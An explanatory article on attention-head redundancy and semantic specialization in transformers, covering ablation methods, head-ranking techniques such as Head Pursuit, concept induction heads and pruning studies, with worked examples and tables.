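# Attention head redundancy and whether heads keep their semantic specialization in larger transformers

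## What an attention head does, and what redundant and specialised mean

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer consists of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each position separately. The attention block consists of attention heads that run in parallel. Each head selects positions to read from and writes a vector computed from the information there. A small model has about a hundred heads, and a very large one has several thousand.

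Some attention heads appear to handle one area of meaning, such as colours or country names. Semantic specialization is a head's consistent and selective involvement in one such area, as distinct from position, syntax or copying. Many heads also seem dispensable. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts that in 2019 Michel and colleagues tested the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model from Google, by removing them, and found that most contributed very little. A head is redundant when its function is also available elsewhere, so that removing that head alone has little effect. A head can be both specialised and redundant, since a specialised head with a backup would also look dispensable, and this makes it hard to find out whether specialization persists as models grow.

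### From query to output

At every token position the model keeps a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and every head and feed-forward block adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

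Write xᵢ for the residual-stream vector at position i. A head has four matrices of learned weights. Three of them turn each vector into a shorter one: a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. In a model that generates text from left to right, the head takes the query at position i and compares it with the key at that position and at every earlier one. The comparison is a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The head divides each score by the square root of d, its own width, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

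aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d )

These are the attention weights. With them the head forms a weighted sum of the values, rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, and the fourth matrix, the output matrix W_O, converts the result back to the length of the residual stream. The whole head is then

head(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

and the model adds this vector to the residual stream at position i. (The formula leaves out a rescaling of the inputs that most models apply first.) Take the text "The capital of France is". At the last word, a head might have a query that matches the key at "France"; it would then copy something about the country forward, and the added vector could make "Paris" a likelier next word. As Elhage and colleagues stress, where a head reads and what it moves are separate matters: queries and keys settle the one, values and the output matrix the other. A habit of attending to country names therefore leaves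 open what the head writes about them.

Descriptions of the transformer usually present a layer differently. The layer stacks the vectors r¹, r² and so on from its H heads into one long vector and multiplies that by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut this matrix into blocks, one per head, and obtain

W_O [r¹; r²; …; rᴴ] = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + … + W_Oᴴ rᴴ

So the attention output of a layer is the sum of the outputs of its heads. No head depends on the output of another head in the same layer, so removing one term from the sum leaves the others unchanged. This lets researchers study heads one at a time. The output is still a sum over heads in newer designs, such as the one described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on two large open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. There the output multiplication happens in two stages, first within groups of heads and then across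 groups, but both stages are linear.

Code meant to switch off one head can instead remove part of every head's output. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that was meant to switch off single heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The program set a head-sized slice of the layer's output to zero, but only after the output matrix had mixed all twelve heads into every slice. On a simple word-copying task, the effects it assigned to the heads had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no member in common. Heads are also independent of each other only within a layer. Later heads and feed-forward blocks read the sum of the heads' outputs, so removing one head changes the input they receive.

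### Redundant heads

Removing a head may have little effect for different reasons. One possibility is that another head duplicates it, reading from the same positions and writing nearly the same vector. Removing one of the two still leaves about half of their combined contribution in the residual stream, which is often enough to keep the correct answer ranked first, but removing both eliminates the function.

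A head may also be idle, writing almost nothing or writing the same vector whatever the text. Because softmax weights sum to one, an ordinary head must always attend to something, but it can attend mostly to a token that adds little to its output. DeepSeek's V4 models relax this constraint by adding a learned term to the softmax denominator of each head, so that a head's total attention can fall close to zero. Attention patterns alone are a poor guide to whether a head is idle. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a first-layer head in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text. The head looks idle, but removing it lowers the model's performance on programming tasks by 47 percentage points.

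In compensation, also called self-repair, a head contributes to the intact model's output, and no other component need be doing the same work. When the head is removed, components in later layers receive a changed input, change their own outputs, and restore part of what the head contributed. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that this can make it difficult to conclude anything about a component's role from its removal.

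Strictly, an idle head is not redundant, since it has no function that could be available elsewhere. In practice it is called redundant because removing it alone gives the same result as removing a single duplicate. The difference matters for specialization. A model could have twenty sharply specialised heads and a thousand idle ones, and the idle ones would be no evidence against the twenty. Duplicates and compensation, however, can hide a specialised head when heads are removed one at a time. Removing heads in groups helps to tell the cases apart, because idle heads can be removed together without hurting performance and duplicates cannot.

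### Two parts of specialization

"Heads specialise in concepts" can mean that a given head serves one concept, or that a given concept depends on few heads. Either can be true without the other. The invented figures below show how many percentage points of accuracy two toy models lose on questions about colours and about countries when one head is removed.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
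|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, colours | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Model A, countries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, colours | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, countries | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In model A, all four heads handle only colour, and the feed-forward blocks handle countries. Colour is spread over all four heads, and no single head matters much. In model B, one head handles both colour and countries, so each concept is fully concentrated in a single head. Model B can arise through superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has separate units, so features share units.

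Increasing a model's size could turn one pattern into the other. Suppose a small model has one colour head and a larger one has four, each as selective as the original. The larger model's heads are still selective, but anyone searching for a single colour head will report that it has gone. Localization is the claim that a concept or capability depends on a small, identifiable set of heads. It is mainly a claim about how concentrated the concept is, and becomes a claim about semantic specialization only if the heads in the set are also selective.

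### Ablation and what to put in a head's place

Researchers usually test such claims by ablation, which means replacing a head's output with something else and measuring how much worse the model performs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) formally defines the options. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over a collection of inputs, and resample ablation with its output on another input drawn at random. In a counterfactual version of resample ablation, the experimenter constructs the other input so that only the information of interest differs, for instance by changing the names in a sentence and keeping the rest.

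The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation can change how important a head appears. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that adds the same constant vector on every input. Later layers have adapted to the constant, so setting it to zero can badly damage the model even though the head carries no information about the text. Mean ablation leaves the constant in place and correctly shows that the head's output hardly depends on the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its mean and a deviation specific to the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The study still relied on zero ablation, because the mean variants it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the head's complete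 output.

Li and Janson argue that replacing a head's output does harm in two ways. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure, and it may also "spoof" later layers by feeding them a value that suggests a different input or is unlike any in training. To isolate deletion, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage, and call this optimal ablation. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better than the best constant, so any damage beyond that level must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component (they counted feed-forward blocks as well as heads), the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling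 and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. In this setting, most of the importance measured by zero ablation was therefore an effect of the zeros. This is only one task in one small model, but it is reason enough to distrust any comparison between two model sizes that also changes the ablation method.

### Necessity, specificity and sufficiency

A set of heads is necessary for a capability if ablating the set lowers performance more than ablating the same number of other heads does. When Bair and colleagues zeroed five heads in Llama 3.1 8B, its score on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, fell by 40.6 points. Huang chose five heads in GPT-2 small using half of the copying examples, then tested them on the other half. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five and 0.051 for sets from the same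 layers. Log-probability was a better measure than accuracy because the model copied correctly 99.5% of the time and could lose much of its confidence without changing an answer.

Specificity is the extent to which ablating the set harms the target concept and spares others. The five mathematics heads did well on this test, since ablating them lowered the model's average on four general benchmarks by only 1.0 point. In the same model, Bair and colleagues found universal heads, whose removal damages many unrelated tasks. Removing one of these, in the second layer, lowered mathematics by 81.3 points, programming by 63.4 and the general benchmarks by 37.9. If a researcher had tested only mathematics, it would have looked like the best mathematics head in the model. Huang's copying heads clearly passed the necessity test but did not convincingly pass this one. Ablating them damaged copying more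 than arithmetic by a margin of 0.139, but random sets reached that margin often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. In a larger rerun, the margin shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274.

Specificity can be poor even when two tasks use different heads. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, ranked heads separately for finding an object in a picture and for judging spatial relations between objects. The two rankings overlapped little. Removing the object-finding heads still sharply lowered accuracy on spatial relations, presumably because judging them depends on information that those heads supply.

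The most demanding test is sufficiency, which checks whether the capability remains after everything outside the set is ablated. When Bair and colleagues kept only the task-specific heads for mathematics and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly, and they describe such heads as "necessary, but not sufficient". The result also depends on the ablation method. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that the reduced model needed more components to work well when ablation used zeros instead of means.

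Redundancy can make the tests of sufficiency and necessity disagree. One of two duplicate heads may complete a sufficient set and still fail the necessity test, because the other head performs the same function when the first is removed. A failed necessity test on a single head is therefore weak evidence that the head has no special role.

### Head counts and the meanings of "larger"

The number of heads in a model is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer. In the table, the figures for the Llama models and for Qwen2.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, come from Bair and colleagues, and those in the last two rows come from DeepSeek's report.

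| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 16 | 32 | 512 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 28 | 24 | 672 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14 billion | 48 | 40 | 1,920 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 43 | 64 | 2,752 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 61 | 128 | 7,808 |

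These counts cover query heads only. In Llama 3.2 1B and all the models below it, several query heads share one set of keys and values. The number of heads grows far more slowly than the number of parameters. The 8B Llama has eight times as many parameters as the 1B but only twice as many heads. The gap is wider in the DeepSeek models because they are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. Adding these blocks adds parameters but no heads.

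"Larger" can mean more layers, more heads in each layer, wider heads or more training data, and these do not always go together. Llama 3.2 3B has fewer heads per layer than Llama 3.2 1B, but more heads in total because it has twelve more layers. Heads in DeepSeek-V4 have 512 dimensions, where 64 or 128 is common. DeepSeek's next model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), has 552 billion parameters in its main network, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash, but only 40 layers. DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens.

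These changes probably affect heads differently. Extra layers add components downstream of a given head that could compensate for its loss. Extra heads within a layer could specialise more narrowly or duplicate one another. A wider head can carry more features, so it might serve several concepts. More training may change what heads do without changing any count in the table. If two models differ in all these respects, comparing them cannot show which change caused a difference in how their heads behave.

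*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) ablated heads that seemed to help a model tell apart the senses of ambiguous words, in one model with 14 million parameters and another with 410 million. Both got worse, but the effect was small in the larger model and vanished at the layer where that model did best. The authors suggest that the functions of individual heads overlap. Such a weak effect is hard to interpret, because the larger model could have no specialised heads for the job, or it could have them while other components compensate for their loss. We need evidence to settle which of these happens as transformers grow, in each sense of growing, and whether one can still trace a concept to a few heads afterwards.

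## How researchers tie a concept to particular heads

One attention head in GPT-2 small, usually called L1H5 (layer 1, head 5, both counted from zero), attends from a word to related words elsewhere in the text. From "cat" it attends to "dog" or "horse", from "red" to "blue" or "green", and from "Monday" to "Tuesday". It gives almost no attention to other copies of the same word. If the text contains no related word, it attends to the marker at the start.

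L1H5 scores far higher than the model's other heads on a simple test that uses shuffled words from hand-picked categories as prompts. The score depends on how much of a head's attention at each word goes to other members of the same category. Mean ablation of earlier components shows that L1H5's attention pattern depends only on the word embeddings and the first feed-forward block. Word order has little effect on it. Researchers can therefore calculate from the weights alone how strongly L1H5 would connect any two words in the vocabulary.

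The same calculation explains why the head avoids repeats. Let x and y be the vectors for two words after the first feed-forward block. Apart from a small remainder, the head's score for the pair is

score(x, y) = Σᵢ λᵢ (pᵢ · x)(pᵢ · y)

where the pᵢ are fixed directions and the λᵢ are their weights. When x and y are the same word, each product is a square, which cannot be negative, so every direction with a negative weight lowers the score. In L1H5, 33 of the 64 weights are negative. Two related words can agree along the positive directions and differ along the negative ones, and so score higher together than either does with itself. Shrinking the negative weights makes words attend to themselves and leaves the categories intact.

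L1H5 is clearly sensitive to meaning, but it isn't specific to one concept, such as colour or animals. It connects related words of almost any kind, including numbers, names and verbs. The evidence also covers only which tokens it attends to. To tie a particular concept to a head, researchers need to examine what the head writes and how changing it affects the model's output.

### Head Pursuit

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, start from a list of words for a concept and rank every head by how well those words describe its output. Their method uses the unembedding matrix, the last matrix in a language model, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. To score a possible next token, the model takes the dot product of that token's row with the final residual-stream vector. A head can therefore make "blue" directly more likely by writing in the direction of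 the row for "blue". An older technique, the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate vector by this matrix to see which words it favours. Head Pursuit extends the idea to many prompts at once and to combinations of words.

The procedure begins by running the model on n prompts and recording what one head writes on each of them, averaged over the tokens of the prompt. The result is a matrix H with one row per prompt. From the unembedding matrix, the researchers keep only the rows for words that belong to the concept, such as the names of countries, and call this smaller matrix D. They then look for coefficients W such that

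H ≈ W D

with only a few of the words in use. An algorithm called simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit adds these words one at a time. If R is the part of H that remains unexplained, the next word is

p = argmaxⱼ Σᵢ | Dⱼ · Rᵢ |

which is the word whose direction overlaps most with the remainder, summed over all prompts. The algorithm then refits the coefficients of all the words chosen so far by least squares, recomputes the remainder and repeats, typically for 50 rounds. A head's score is the share of the variance in H that the finished approximation explains. If colour words reproduce 40% of the variance in a head's output, its colour score is 0.4.

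The same algorithm can describe a head without a concept chosen in advance if the whole vocabulary serves as the dictionary. Basile and colleagues did this for Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. For one head in layer 24, the first five words were "British", "American", "European", "German" and "English". For a head in layer 25, all five were names of months. The list for a head they label "Politics" was less neat, with "COVID", "Soviet", "Obama", "Biden" and "Clinton". The logit lens produced noisier lists, with "Sunday" and "breakfast" at the top for the months head.

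Basile and colleagues test a ranking by multiplying the outputs of the top heads by −1, which is a harsher intervention than ablation. Zeroing a head that writes a vector h removes h from the residual stream, whereas flipping its sign removes 2h and pushes the model against the concept. If two heads are duplicates, flipping one also cancels the other's output. Sign flips can therefore reveal heads that single ablations miss, but a large effect does not prove that the model needed those heads.

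For the test on TriviaQA, the concept was country names, which make up just over 6% of the answers. The researchers chose heads using the training questions and measured the effect on separate test questions. Flipping 8 heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably lowered performance on questions with a country as the answer. Performance on the other questions fell more gradually as more heads were flipped. Some of that decline is expected, since many trivia questions involve countries even when the answer is something else. Flipping heads chosen with the logit lens lowered performance equally on both kinds of question, so those heads mattered for answering questions but not for countries in particular.

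As a control in each experiment, the researchers also flipped 10 random sets of heads. Each set had as many heads in each layer as the chosen set but shared none with it. Flipping these sets had no significant effect on TriviaQA. This control tests whether the chosen heads are necessary. The evidence that they are specific to countries is the gap between country answers and other answers.

The next test used a vaguer concept, toxic language. The researchers had Llama 3.1 pick out the toxic words in Mistral's responses to two sets of provocative prompts, RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET). They used those words as the dictionary, flipped the top heads and counted toxic responses with a separate classifier. The table gives the counts relative to the unmodified model, with the median for the random heads. A value of 1.00 means no change.

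| Prompts | Heads flipped | Head Pursuit | Logit lens | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| RTP | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| RTP | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| TET | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| TET | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

Toxic responses became less common but did not disappear, and on RTP, flipping the second 16 heads made almost no further difference. The advantage over the logit lens was also smaller than for countries. With 32 heads flipped, toxic words not used to choose the heads fell to 0.72 of their original frequency on RTP and 0.56 on TET, so the heads' effect was not limited to the words in the list.

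The clearest results come from image captions. Basile and colleagues had LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a version of Mistral-7B with an image encoder attached, caption photographs from the Flickr30k collection. They chose heads for colours, sentiments and quantity, flipped them, and counted how often words for each concept still appeared. Again, 1.00 means no change. The last column shows how well the captions matched human ones with 16 chosen heads flipped.

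| Concept | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 16 random heads | Caption quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Sentiments | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| Quantity | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.03 | 0.83 |

Multiplying the outputs of 16 colour heads by −1 removed the word "pink" from a caption about a dachshund in a pink sweater and left the rest unchanged. Multiplying the outputs by 5 had the opposite effect. With 16 heads, sentiment words became about five times as common and colour words 39% more common. These results show that a few heads can control whether the model mentions colour. The model might still recognise colours, though, since it could leave "pink" out of a caption and still be able to answer a direct question about the sweater.

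Quantity behaves differently from the other two concepts. Flipping 8 heads hardly changes the captions, while flipping 16 removes nine tenths of the quantity words. Several heads may process quantity redundantly, so that the captions change much only when most of those heads are flipped. Alternatively, one crucial head may rank between ninth and sixteenth.

The same ambiguity affects the result that Basile and colleagues connect with redundancy. They asked LLaVA to classify images from six datasets, using the class names as the dictionary. Flipping 16 heads cut accuracy to 0.28 of its original level on handwritten digits and to 0.01 on traffic signs. On DTD, a dataset of textures, accuracy stayed at 0.94, against a median of 0.99 for random heads. The researchers see this as a hint of "higher head redundancy" for textures. With 32 heads flipped, accuracy on DTD fell to 0.58, while flipping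 random heads left it at 0.96, so the model depends on some of those 32 heads. But texture names may be a poor guide to the heads that recognise textures, so the most important ones may have ranked below the first 16. Flipping only the heads ranked 17 to 32 would help to separate the two explanations. If that alone produced most of the drop, poor ranking would be the likelier cause.

Comparing the heads chosen for different datasets gives better evidence that they specialize by meaning. The datasets of handwritten digits and house numbers share many of their top heads, and so do the two datasets of satellite and aerial images. Intervening on the heads chosen for digits also makes the model worse at recognizing traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. Basile and colleagues ran the classification and captioning tests on other models too, including one with 12 billion parameters and one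 with 13 billion.

### Concept induction heads

An ordinary induction head copies one token at a time. When a token repeats, the head finds the earlier occurrence and makes the token that followed it more likely. This is enough to repeat a text exactly, but it does not explain translation, where the output has different tokens and often a different number of them. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept induction heads, which attend to the last token of a word and copy the meaning of the whole word.

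They find these heads by a causal test. Take the word "waxwing", which a model might split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The clean prompt is a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, the same random tokens again, and "w". The corrupted prompt has different tokens in its first half, so it contains no "waxwing" to copy. The researchers take one head's output from the clean prompt, at the last random token before the final "w", and insert it at the same place in the corrupted prompt. The head's score is the average rise in the probability of the second token, c₂, over a collection C of 1,024 names and phrases:

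score = (1/|C|) Σ_c [ P(c₂ | corrupted prompt, head's clean output inserted) − P(c₂ | corrupted prompt) ]

The test is informative because it uses the second token. At the position where the head writes, the next token is "w", which an ordinary induction head could supply. A head that makes "ax" more likely, two tokens ahead, is probably carrying the whole word. The head could instead be copying an arbitrary run of tokens, so the researchers repeated the test with random tokens in place of the words. The largest effects were then at least three times smaller in all four models they studied, which have between 6.9 and 8 billion parameters.

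Inserting a head's output is better than removing it for detecting redundant heads. The corrupted prompt gives the other heads nothing to copy, so each of two duplicate heads raises the probability of the correct answer when its output is inserted alone. A head that works only in combination with others could still score close to zero.

Feucht and colleagues then used mean ablation to test what the heads do. They gave the models a list of ten words followed by the start of a second list, which repeated the first or gave translations, synonyms or antonyms of its words. In Llama 2 7B, ablating the top concept heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but left the model's ability to copy nonsense intact. Ablating the top token heads did the reverse. With 32 token heads ablated, the model paraphrased a sentence it would normally have copied word for word. The separation was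 less clear in Pythia-6.9B and for single-token words.

Ordinary English words were an exception. Llama 2 could still copy them after either ablation because one set of heads can copy them by spelling and the other by meaning.

In another experiment, the researchers took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama 2 was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function vector heads, which carry information about the task to perform, changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The model therefore seems to use largely different heads to handle the meaning of a word and the instruction to translate it.

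Later studies have reused the method. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) adds the value and output matrices of the top concept heads into a "concept lens", which extracts the meaning of a word from a residual-stream vector. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) adapts the score to pronouns and reports that ablating a small set of heads causes large, consistent drops in accuracy.

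Concept induction heads are good evidence that some heads work with meaning instead of spelling. However, they specialise in an operation, copying, and they perform it whether the concept is a bird or a child. This makes them more like L1H5 than the colour heads of Head Pursuit, so finding them in a larger model would not show that the model has a head for colours.

### Scalable Attention Module Discovery

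Scalable Attention Module Discovery, which Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) present in *From Concepts to Components*, represents a concept by a single vector v instead of a list of words. The vector can be a row of the unembedding matrix or an average of the model's internal activations on examples of the concept. For each head, the method computes the cosine similarity between v and the head's output a(p) on each example prompt p, and takes the average over the set of examples P:

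score = (1/|P|) Σ_p cos( a(p), v )

The K heads with the highest scores form the concept's "module". To test it, the researchers multiply the outputs of those heads by a number s. A value above 1 amplifies the concept, and a negative value works against it. The search needs only one pass through the model for each example, so applying it to large models takes little compute.

For reasoning, v was the average activation on 100 mathematics questions from GSM8K, and the module had five heads. Amplifying the module by 1.4 raised the GSM8K score of Llama 3.1 8B from 84.61% to 85.44%, and amplifying by 1.2 raised Gemma 7B's score from 54.36% to 56.71%. The researchers had searched for the best value of s for each model. Llama's gain amounts to about 11 of the 1,319 test questions, and the same intervention lowered its score on one programming benchmark by 1.8 points, more than twice its gain in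 mathematics. This is weak evidence for a reasoning module. The 100 questions share a style and a subject as well as a need for reasoning, so v reflects all three, along with any activation common to all texts. A head that always adds the same vector could therefore score well against v without doing any reasoning.

The results for images are stronger. Su and colleagues applied the method to a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens. Each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels counted as a concept, with 200 training images as its examples and its row of the unembedding matrix as v. As s fell from 1 to −1 for just three heads per label, accuracy on the target label quickly dropped to 0%, while the error over all labels rose much less. Su and colleagues suspect that labels similar to the target may have suffered more than others.

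These three heads cannot belong to one label alone. The model has 144 heads, so if each of 1,000 labels has a set of three, the average head is in about 21 sets. The overall error is not sensitive enough to reveal damage to other labels, because it would rise by no more than two percentage points even if 20 of them lost all their accuracy. To show that the heads are selective, researchers would have to report the damage to each label, especially labels with overlapping sets.

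### What the rankings can miss

Head Pursuit depends on its word list, and Basile and colleagues name incomplete or noisy lists as a limitation. They encountered the problem in Google's Gemma 3, whose tokenizer splits some sentiment words into pieces, which led the algorithm to select heads that produce single letters. This stopped when they restricted the list to words that are single tokens. The same problem could easily distort a comparison between models with different tokenizers, because the same word list would give different dictionaries.

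The method also assumes that a head's output is a linear combination of word directions. A head that writes colour information in a form that only later layers convert into words would score poorly on colour words, even if the model could not name a colour without it. Searches that start from ablation results, such as the compressed sensing used by Bair and colleagues, avoid this problem, although compensation can distort their results. Scores based on cosine similarity or a share of variance also ignore the size of a head's output, so a head that writes very little can rank first if its output points in the right direction.

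A more basic problem is that a ranking always puts some heads at the top, even if none specializes in the concept. Head Pursuit will return eight heads for countries, and it would also return eight for a list of random words. Even a stable ranking can fail to identify specialized heads. When Huang ranked the heads of GPT-2 small for copying on two halves of the data, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.974, yet the top five heads were not reliably specific to copying. The same procedure did find specificity in DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads (p = 0.001). *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) addresses the problem by comparing each head's alignment with a concept against its alignment with 5,000 random directions that have similar statistical properties. In every model tested, some heads passed this test. Text models had fewer of these heads than vision models, and the number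 varied more from concept to concept.

Comparing a chosen set of heads with random sets is a weaker check when there are only ten random sets. Huang calculates a p-value as (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of random sets and k is the number that do at least as well as the chosen one. With ten random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, however large the effect. Huang used 1,000 random sets without any new runs by averaging single-head effects already measured. Basile and colleagues change all the heads in a set together, which captures interactions between them but requires a new run for every set.

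Two reasonable criteria can also choose different heads. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms and translation. They ranked heads first by how much inserting a head's output restored the right answer, and then by how similar that output stayed when the same relation appeared in another language or as a multiple-choice question. In all four models they tested, the two top-five lists had no head in common. *Gaze Heads* (2026) compares three ways of finding heads that attend to relevant parts of an image, and only one head appears in more than one of the three top-ten lists. A claim that a concept sits in a few heads therefore depends on the criterion used to find them, and comparisons between model sizes have to use the same criterion.

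Even then, differences in head count can distort comparisons between models. The two top-100 lists of Opiełka and colleagues share 28 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and only 6 in the 70B version. The 8B model has 1,024 heads and the 70B model has 5,120, so two random lists of 100 would share about 10 heads in the smaller model and 2 in the larger. The overlap is about three times what chance would produce in both models, so the drop from 28 to 6 is not evidence that the two functions separate as the model grows.

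## Duplicate and idle heads

A model can gain heads without gaining any ability, and the extra heads can make its specialised ones look weaker. Suppose a small model has one colour head, which raises the logit of "blue" over that of "green" by 4 whenever "blue" is the right word. (A logit is a model's score for a possible next token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities.) Now copy this head within its layer, keep the query, key and value matrices, and halve the output matrix of both copies. Both copies compute the same vector r, so together they add

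½ W_O r + ½ W_O r = W_O r

to the residual stream, exactly as the single head did. The enlarged model gives the same output as the original on every text. Yet each copy now raises the logit by only 2, and with k copies each would raise it by 4/k. A researcher who requires a colour head to contribute at least 3 logits would find one in the original model and none in the enlarged one.

Head Pursuit and scores based on cosine similarity ignore the size of a head's output, so each copy would score as high as the original. If every head in the model had a copy, a list of the top eight would contain only four distinct heads.

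### Removing heads in pairs

To find out whether two heads A and B depend on each other, researchers can ablate each alone and then both together. If L(A) is the loss from ablating A, the interaction term is

I(A, B) = L(A, B) − L(A) − L(B)

Removing one of the halved copies lowers the output by 2 logits and removing both lowers it by 4, so the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. If either of two heads suffices, removing one has no effect and removing both lowers the output by all 4 logits, so the interaction is 4. This could happen if a later feed-forward block writes "blue" at full strength as soon as one of the heads supplies a colour signal. The interaction is negative when one head only passes on what another wrote, since removing either one already removes the whole effect.

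| Pair of heads | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved copies | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B passes on A's output | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

An interaction of zero does not rule out duplication, because two unrelated heads that each contribute 2 logits give the same numbers as the halved copies.

The result also depends on how the researcher measures loss. Suppose the rest of the model favours "green" by 1 logit. "Blue" leads by 3 with both copies in place, leads by 1 with one copy, and trails by 1 with neither. Accuracy on this question stays at 100% until both copies are gone, so the interaction in accuracy is 100 percentage points, the largest possible, even though the interaction in logits is zero. These logit figures assume that later layers do not compensate for a missing head, which would reduce the loss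 from removing either copy alone.

Testing every pair of heads quickly becomes impractical as models grow. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 30 million pairs. Pairwise tests can also miss larger redundant groups. If any one of three heads is sufficient, ablating any two of them has no effect. Researchers need a way to choose which heads to test together that takes less compute.

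### Three measures of redundancy

One sign that two heads are duplicates is that they attend to the same tokens. *ProxyAttn* (2025) takes the 1,024 tokens that one head attends to most and adds up another head's attention to them. Some of this overlap comes from tokens that almost every head attends to, such as the first token in the text, so the study removed those tokens and rescaled the remaining weights. It still found substantial overlap. The measure works best on long texts, because 1,024 tokens are most of a 1,500-token text and almost any two heads would show high overlap. It also doesn't measure what the heads output. Two heads can attend to the same word, but one can pass on its meaning and the other its grammatical number.

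Comparing outputs avoids that problem. A researcher can take the vectors that two heads add at the same position and average their cosine similarity over many texts. The halved copies would score 1, but so would two idle heads that always write the same constant vector, unless the researcher first subtracts each head's mean output. Low similarity doesn't prove that two heads are independent, because they can supply the same answer in different forms. Llama 2's heads for copying by spelling and its heads for copying by meaning do this with ordinary English words. A backup head that contributes only after another head is removed would also look unrelated to that head in the intact model.

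The third measure is the share of heads that researchers can remove before performance falls by a fixed amount. It tests function directly, so it counts a backup head whatever its output looks like. But it doesn't distinguish duplicates from idle heads, and it depends on the order of removal. When either of two heads suffices, removing one alone has no effect, so both rank as unimportant, and a researcher who starts with the least important heads soon removes both. The measure can also undercount halved copies. A model made up entirely of such pairs could do without half of its heads, but only if the output matrices of the remaining heads were doubled. Without that correction, the measured share could be far below 50%.

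### Early pruning studies

Pruning means removing heads permanently. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig scored the importance of every head in BERT and in a translation model with 16 heads per layer, then pruned 10% of the heads at a time, starting with the lowest scores. According to *Compression of Deep Learning Models for Text* (2020), a survey, they could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm. Performance dropped sharply when they pruned more.

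Voita, Talbot and colleagues also pruned a translation model in 2019. They attached a gate to each head and trained the model with a penalty on the number of open gates, which pushed it to switch off the less important heads. The remaining heads can adapt during this training, so the method measures how few heads a model can learn to work with. Michel and colleagues measured how many heads a model can lose after training. The subtitle of Voita's paper, "Specialized heads do the heavy lifting, the rest can be pruned", links pruning to specialization.

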